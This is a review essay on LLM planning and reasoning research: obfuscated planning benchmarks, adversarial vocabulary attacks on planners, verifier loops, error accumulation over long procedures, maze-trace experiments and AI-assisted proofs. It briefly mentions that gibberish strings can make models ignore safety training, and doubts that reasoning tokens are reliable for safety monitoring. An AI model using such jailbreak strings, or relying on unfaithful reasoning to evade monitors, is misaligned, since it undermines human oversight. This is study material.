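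o1-preview was also slow and expensive. It took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary problem and 83 on an obfuscated one, and cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 problems, with or without obfuscation, in an average of about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. These differences are a good reason to use Fast Downward if you have a formal description of your problem, but they aren't evidence about whether o1 plans, since people are also much slower than Fast Downward.

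### Frontier models against competition winners

Most of these results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026) compared LLMs with the best planning programs on much harder problems. Corrêa and Seipp are planning researchers who helped write Scorpion Maidu, one of the programs in the comparison, so they had no obvious reason to favour the LLMs.

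The researchers generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in all. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps. Each LLM received the formal description of the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but couldn't use any tools. The planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. A program called a verifier checked whether each plan the LLMs produced was correct. To obfuscate problems, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

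| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small and depends on the choice of domains. Gemini won 44 to 23 on Childsnack, a sandwich-making domain, but lost 16 to 31 on Rovers, a planetary exploration domain. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would have been ahead overall. Still, two years earlier researchers were testing whether an LLM could reliably stack five blocks.

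The results on obfuscated problems matter more for the claim about how models produce plans. With names obfuscated, GPT-5 solved about 26% fewer problems and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer, so both relied heavily on names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by under 6%, so it comes close to passing Kambhampati's test.

Gemini recognised some of the disguised domains, which could support the retrieval explanation, but recognition doesn't seem to be what kept its score up. Corrêa and colleagues read its intermediate tokens and found that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse on those four when the domains were disguised. It only went from 141 solved problems to 134 on them, and from 104 to 97 on the four it recognised. However, the intermediate tokens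 may not reveal everything the model recognised.

The results also count against a broad claim about scaling. Successive GPT models solved 0, then 20, then 205 problems. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the last increase mainly to training for reasoning, so it is a success for scaling after pretraining.

The planning programs still need far fewer computing resources. They run on a single processor core and usually finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more intermediate tokens on the obfuscated problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The comparison also accepted any valid plan, and planning programs remain much better at finding the shortest one.

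### What still goes wrong

Three studies from 2026 report continuing weaknesses, but none of them tested Gemini 3.1 Pro or another leading model of that year.

In the smallest study, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time. They tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, an older, non-reasoning LLM. It solved 27 of the 40 problems with the original names and 16 with all the names replaced. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (52% to 80% and 26% to 55%) and overlap slightly. The study supports the view that such models gradually lose accuracy as the original names are replaced, which was already fairly clear from PlanBench.

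*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) presents a more serious problem for reasoning models. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small LLM to invent misleading vocabularies, rewarding it whenever a larger model failed to plan with them. They used a symbolic solver to confirm that every renamed problem was still solvable. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 89% with ordinary names to 56% with random words and 33% with the optimised ones. The figures for o4-mini were 92%, 44% and 40%. In an easy task that involves fetching a key and unlocking a door, R1's success rate fell from 83% to 14%. The attacks also worked on Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b.

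When the researchers asked R1 to guess what each misleading word stood for, it recovered most of the original meanings, and it planned well once they rewrote the problem using its guesses. GPT-4 had mostly failed even when given a correct translation. So R1 seems able to decode the problem and to solve it, but it doesn't reliably do both at once without a prompt. This is a serious weakness in any system that has to work with unfamiliar terminology. It is weaker evidence that R1 can't reason, especially as we don't know how people would cope with words chosen to mislead them.

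The most interesting of the three, for the scaling claim, is by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They asked whether planning is one ability or several. Their data were answers to 1,040 questions of eight types, such as which actions are available now or which facts can never become true. They fitted several statistical models, and the best balance of fit and simplicity came from one with two abilities:

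P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are an LLM's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ converts each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

They call the first ability operational reasoning, which means working out whether an action is available and what it will change. It improved with model size and with more intermediate tokens. The second, structural enumeration, means identifying which states can be reached from a given one and what every plan must pass through, and it hardly improved. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of what was reachable, its accuracy on questions about reachable states rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the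 program described the problem wrongly or listed the states incorrectly.

This looks like the kind of limit skeptics of scaling expect. But Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families, with at most 27 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Their result is also compatible with Gemini's success, because finding one plan doesn't always require surveying the possibilities. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal, which always works and needs almost no search. Surveying the possibilities is more useful for showing that no plan exists, which o1-preview did badly.

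### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati thinks LLMs can be useful for planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them to guess plans that other programs then check. The LLM proposes a plan and, if necessary, translates it into a format that the verifiers can read. Some verifiers check hard constraints, such as whether every precondition holds or a trip stays within budget. Other critics, which may be LLMs, judge style. If all the verifiers of hard constraints accept the plan, the system outputs it. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the LLM tries again. The criticism can be a simple "no", one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair.

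Any plan the system outputs is guaranteed to be correct, as long as the verifiers have an accurate description of the domain. People have to supply that description, though an LLM can help draft it. The system isn't guaranteed to find a plan, because the LLM may never propose a good one. The group didn't want LLMs to check their own plans because GPT-4 had been no better at verifying answers than at producing them. On graph-colouring puzzles, self-criticism made GPT-4's results worse, because the model sometimes rejected a correct answer and moved on to a wrong one.

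In the 2023 study the group tried the loop on problems that GPT-4 had failed at first, 50 from each domain. Within 15 rounds of criticism it solved 41 in Blocksworld and 35 in package delivery, but only 5 in Mystery Blocksworld, where it rarely proposed anything close to a working plan. The loop helped o1-preview a great deal, as Valmeekam and colleagues found:

| Task | Alone | In the loop | Cost alone | Cost in the loop |
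|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Blocksworld problems | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. If o1-preview had an independent 23.6% chance of solving each larger Blocksworld problem on every attempt, seven attempts would solve about 85% of them without any useful criticism. The longest problems were much harder than the rest, so retries without criticism would probably have solved fewer, and the criticism probably helped, but the experiment didn't separate the two effects. The loop can also make a cheap model competitive with a reasoning model. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini in the loop scored 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 94% alone for $2.70.

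### How much of "LLMs can't plan" is left

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that LLMs "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". One of their arguments was that an LLM takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the question, so it can't be doing principled reasoning. This argument is weak against reasoning models, which can spend more time on harder problems by writing more intermediate tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and said that step-by-step prompting changes the original task. Perhaps it does, but developers now sell the model and its intermediate tokens as a single system, and that system can plan.

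"LLMs can't plan" was a fair summary of GPT-4 but is false of the best reasoning models, at least when any valid plan will do. One could defend the claim by saying it was always limited to LLMs without reasoning training, which the group's distinction between LLMs and large reasoning models (LRMs) allows. But then it would not apply to the models people now use for hard problems.

The point about guarantees has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems. A sound planning program returns no plan when it fails, whereas an LLM can return one that doesn't work. Anyone relying on an LLM's plan should therefore still run a verifier, even if the LLM is usually right.

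## Whether models carry out the procedures they write down

A verifier can show that a plan works, but not how the model came up with it. Reasoning models write out what looks like their working, so researchers have tested whether models can follow a procedure accurately for many steps, and whether the written working has much to do with how they get their answers.

### Accuracy over many steps

Two early studies were discouraging. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested models on multiplication. The models did well on short numbers and badly on longer ones, although the procedure is the same at any length. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of each calculation to calculations in their training data. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell when they changed only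 the numbers, and fell much further when they added a remark that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer.

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), became much better known. It tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size, using a simulator to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. The other puzzles involved swapping red and blue checkers along a line, ferrying actors and their agents across a river, and restacking blocks.

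Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. On easy puzzles the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on hard ones. The reasoning models wrote more intermediate tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to write fewer near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, although most were well below their token limit. The researchers then put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle in the prompt, so that the models only had to execute it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

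*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, replied that the tests confused reasoning with "typing". A model can only output so much text, and a long solution isn't necessarily difficult. Some of the river puzzles were also impossible, because no more than five pairs can cross under the rules when the boat holds three.

These objections are correct, but they don't explain all of the failures. At ten tokens a move, 13 disks would need over 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. But eight disks would need only about 2,550, and the models were already failing at that size. Claude also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

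Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves. Suppose a model's errors are independent and never corrected. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it solves the whole puzzle with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. At 99.99% per move it succeeds about 90% of the time. At 99% it solves five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. So we should expect a collapse to zero even from a system that understands the procedure and occasionally slips. Supplying the algorithm wouldn't help much either, because it wouldn't prevent those slips.

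A constant rate of slips doesn't fit Apple's results very well, though, because Claude made more errors per move on larger puzzles. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If we take that as 95% of attempts correct, the same error rate per move would give about 66% with eight disks, but almost all of Claude's attempts at that size were wrong. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve.

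Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tried to measure this. Their main task was to put a scrambled list into a given order by swapping neighbours, which a search program does in under a tenth of a second. They modelled the chance of an error at step d as a baseline plus an amount that grows with d. For GPT-4o the fitted version is

ε(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

so by step 20 the error rate has doubled to 4%. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)), which gives 34% at 30 steps. GPT-4o did score 34% there, compared with the 55% that a constant 2% error rate would give. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same accuracy curve, but a statistical test did reject the constant rate.

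Each of the twelve models fell below 50% accuracy somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. This fits o1-preview's poor results on Blocksworld plans of at least 20 steps. On problems of more than 20 steps, the models scored 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver, which supports the division of labour in LLM-Modulo. Encouraging a model to write more added about one percentage point. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions also added about one point, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of a ceiling in the architecture.

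One small model and 5,000 examples seem weak evidence for an architectural ceiling. The results by model size are more useful for judging the scaling claim. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached the 50% point at 19 or 20 steps and models with 70 to 72 billion reached it at 28, so roughly ten times the parameters gave about 40% more steps, a real but slow improvement. Training for reasoning may be the better route, since o3-mini reached the 50% point latest, at 31 steps. Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe their figures as lower bounds.

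None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that Apple's results came from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may well be right, but OpenAI sells those models, and he offered no new measurements, saying only that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab found much the same as Apple, told the magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call this reasoning. That seems right, and it makes the collapse an important finding about reliability. But the collapse is poor evidence that the models weren't reasoning, because a person writing out 1,023 moves by hand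 would probably make mistakes too.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group has examined the intermediate tokens. Checking them is hard in a commercial model, which can write pages of ambiguous English about a simple problem. So in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a task where every intermediate step has an exact meaning.

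The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30×30 grid. A standard algorithm called A* solves it by keeping an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of cells it has finished with. For each cell n it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. The researchers had A* print a line each time it added or closed a cell. This gave them a trace of the search for every maze.

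They trained a network of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and the correct path. They also wrote a checker that replays the trace the model writes for a new maze. The checker rejects a trace that, for example, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, walks into a wall, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

They then shuffled the traces, so that the model trained on each maze with its correct path but with the trace of a search through a different maze in between. If models benefit from traces because they learn to carry out the search, the shuffling should have ruined their performance. The table gives results in percent for two kinds of maze, one without loops and one with randomly placed walls. Each model was tested on the kind it trained on, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths.

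| Maze and training data | Correct paths | Valid traces, among correct paths | Correct paths after reinforcement learning | Valid traces after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, paths only | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
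| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

Traces helped a great deal, and it didn't matter that they belonged to the wrong maze. Accuracy dipped when the researchers swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped them all, so perhaps the model needs a consistent pattern more than a correct one. Reinforcement learning made the random-wall model much better at finding paths while its traces got worse. Malformed lines became less common, but the share of traces whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%.

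Harder mazes got longer traces only when the mazes were familiar. The rank correlation between difficulty and trace length was 0.98 on familiar mazes and 0.02 on unfamiliar ones. A model trained on complex mazes solved five of 100 grids with open space between start and goal, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

Valmeekam and colleagues infer that when intermediate tokens help, their meaning isn't the reason. The swapped traces prove that a model can benefit from tokens whose apparent meaning is irrelevant, but a model that doesn't need the meaning may still use it. On familiar mazes, the loop-free model trained on correct traces wrote a valid search trace for 97.7% of the mazes it solved, even though the checker rejects a trace of thousands of tokens for a single mistake. Correct answers came with valid traces less often as problems got harder. In a separate test,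 only about half of the correct answers to the longest problems had valid traces.

The swapped model must not be solving the maze through the words it writes. One natural explanation is that each extra token gives the network another round of computation, which it can use on the problem whatever the token is. In a 2024 New York University study described by Quanta Magazine, strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, which supports this explanation.

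The models were also small and trained only on mazes. An appendix to the study reports rather different results for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained LLM. It scored higher on all five kinds of maze when trained on correct traces than when trained on swapped ones. On one unfamiliar kind, it scored 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main finding, because the model trained on swapped traces still did far better than the untrained one. But training on paths alone did at least as well as training on swapped traces for almost every kind of maze, so the irrelevant traces contributed little or nothing. The content of the traces seems to have mattered in Qwen3-8B, the one model in the study that resembles a commercial LLM.

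### "Stop anthropomorphizing"

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from these results that names like "reasoning trace" are wishful mnemonics that mislead users and researchers. One example is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1, when the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but according to Kambhampati and colleagues, the only change in the model is one more token in its context.

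They suggest, tentatively, that intermediate tokens are additions to the prompt that the model has learned to make for itself. For a task T there may be some extra text PA such that

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(x) is what the model writes after x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the extra text than without it. Training then amounts to learning a function PA = f_θ(T, LLM) that finds useful text for each task. This text doesn't have to make sense to people. Strings of gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety training, so meaningless text can have large and specific effects.

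This hypothesis excludes very little. A correct and relevant chain of reasoning would satisfy the inequality as well as gibberish would, so we can't use the formula to determine which of the two a given model is writing. To find out, researchers have to damage the text and see whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine reports one such study, of open reasoning models on mathematics questions, in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer. Much of the text was therefore padding, but a large share of the steps did have an effect. On ConceptARC, the rule a model stated usually matched the grid it produced.

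Kambhampati and colleagues make a more careful claim than their title suggests. They say that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can read, and that it may be a coincidence when they do. They exempt messages that a model sends to outside tools, which must be in a form the tools can use. They also think it unwise to rely on intermediate tokens to monitor a model's safety until someone shows that the tokens correspond to what the model computes.

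The paper's most practical evidence is about trust. Members of the group ran an experiment in which people saw a model's answers but could not check them. Those who also saw the intermediate tokens, or a summary of them, trusted both right and wrong answers more, and so accepted more wrong ones. This is a good reason not to present such text as an explanation, even if it is often meaningful.

### The mathematics of 2026

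If the reasoning that models write down is mostly mumbling, it is surprising that it has led to so much mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, one of his best-known questions. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number can't grow much faster than n, and the standard examples came from a rescaled grid. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beats the conjectured limit by a power of n, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2026), describes a general-purpose model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or for this problem.

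The model doesn't seem to have looked up the answer. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, notes that many mathematicians had tried the problem and may have missed the counterexample because they believed the conjecture. Anthropic's Mythos could also solve it, sometimes with a different argument, according to the newsletter *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order*. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, however, describes the proof as a clever combination of existing ideas from several subfields, with no genuinely new technique. A defender of the approximate retrieval view could cite this as support, but if combining known ideas into a proof nobody had found counts as retrieval, so does much of what mathematicians publish.

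Bubeck says the model reasoned as a person would, without Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. This makes the result harder for skeptics to explain. A long proof fails if one essential step fails, so the model must have made very few errors or caught them itself. The Tower of Hanoi calculation assumed that a model couldn't catch its own errors. Bubeck's claim that anyone can see the reasoning because OpenAI released it is weaker, since the raw tokens remain private. As Quanta Magazine points out, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

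When Quanta Magazine asked Kambhampati about the unit distance result, he acknowledged the achievement, saying "We are in wondrous times." He still favours approximate retrieval as the explanation for what models do, and now places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He has thus partly retreated from his group's 2024 concession that o1 was an "approximate reasoner". He thinks reasoning models improve fastest in mathematics and code because programs can check the answers, which gives developers a clear training signal. In his view, the models absorb many examples of what correct steps look like and stitch them together, mostly without learning the underlying algorithm. He compares the intermediate tokens to words people mumble to jog their memory.

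Mitchell said that reasoning models work, but that the text they write isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them, and much of it can be removed. She compared them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though nobody knows what associations it relies on. She still wants models to get right answers for the right reasons, because otherwise it is hard to know when to trust them.

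Both spoke in July, before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No training data contained a proof, so Claude could not have retrieved one in any ordinary sense. But Lean checks only the proof, not the process that produced it, and would have accepted the same 17 million lines if every intermediate token had been a dot.

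That leaves the mechanism claim open, but researchers could test it. The companies that hide their models' raw tokens could damage or swap those tokens partway through a hard proof and see whether the model still finishes. If it did, Kambhampati would have strong evidence from the models that matter most. If the model failed when the tokens' meaning changed but succeeded when only their wording changed, it would be hard to keep calling them mumbling.
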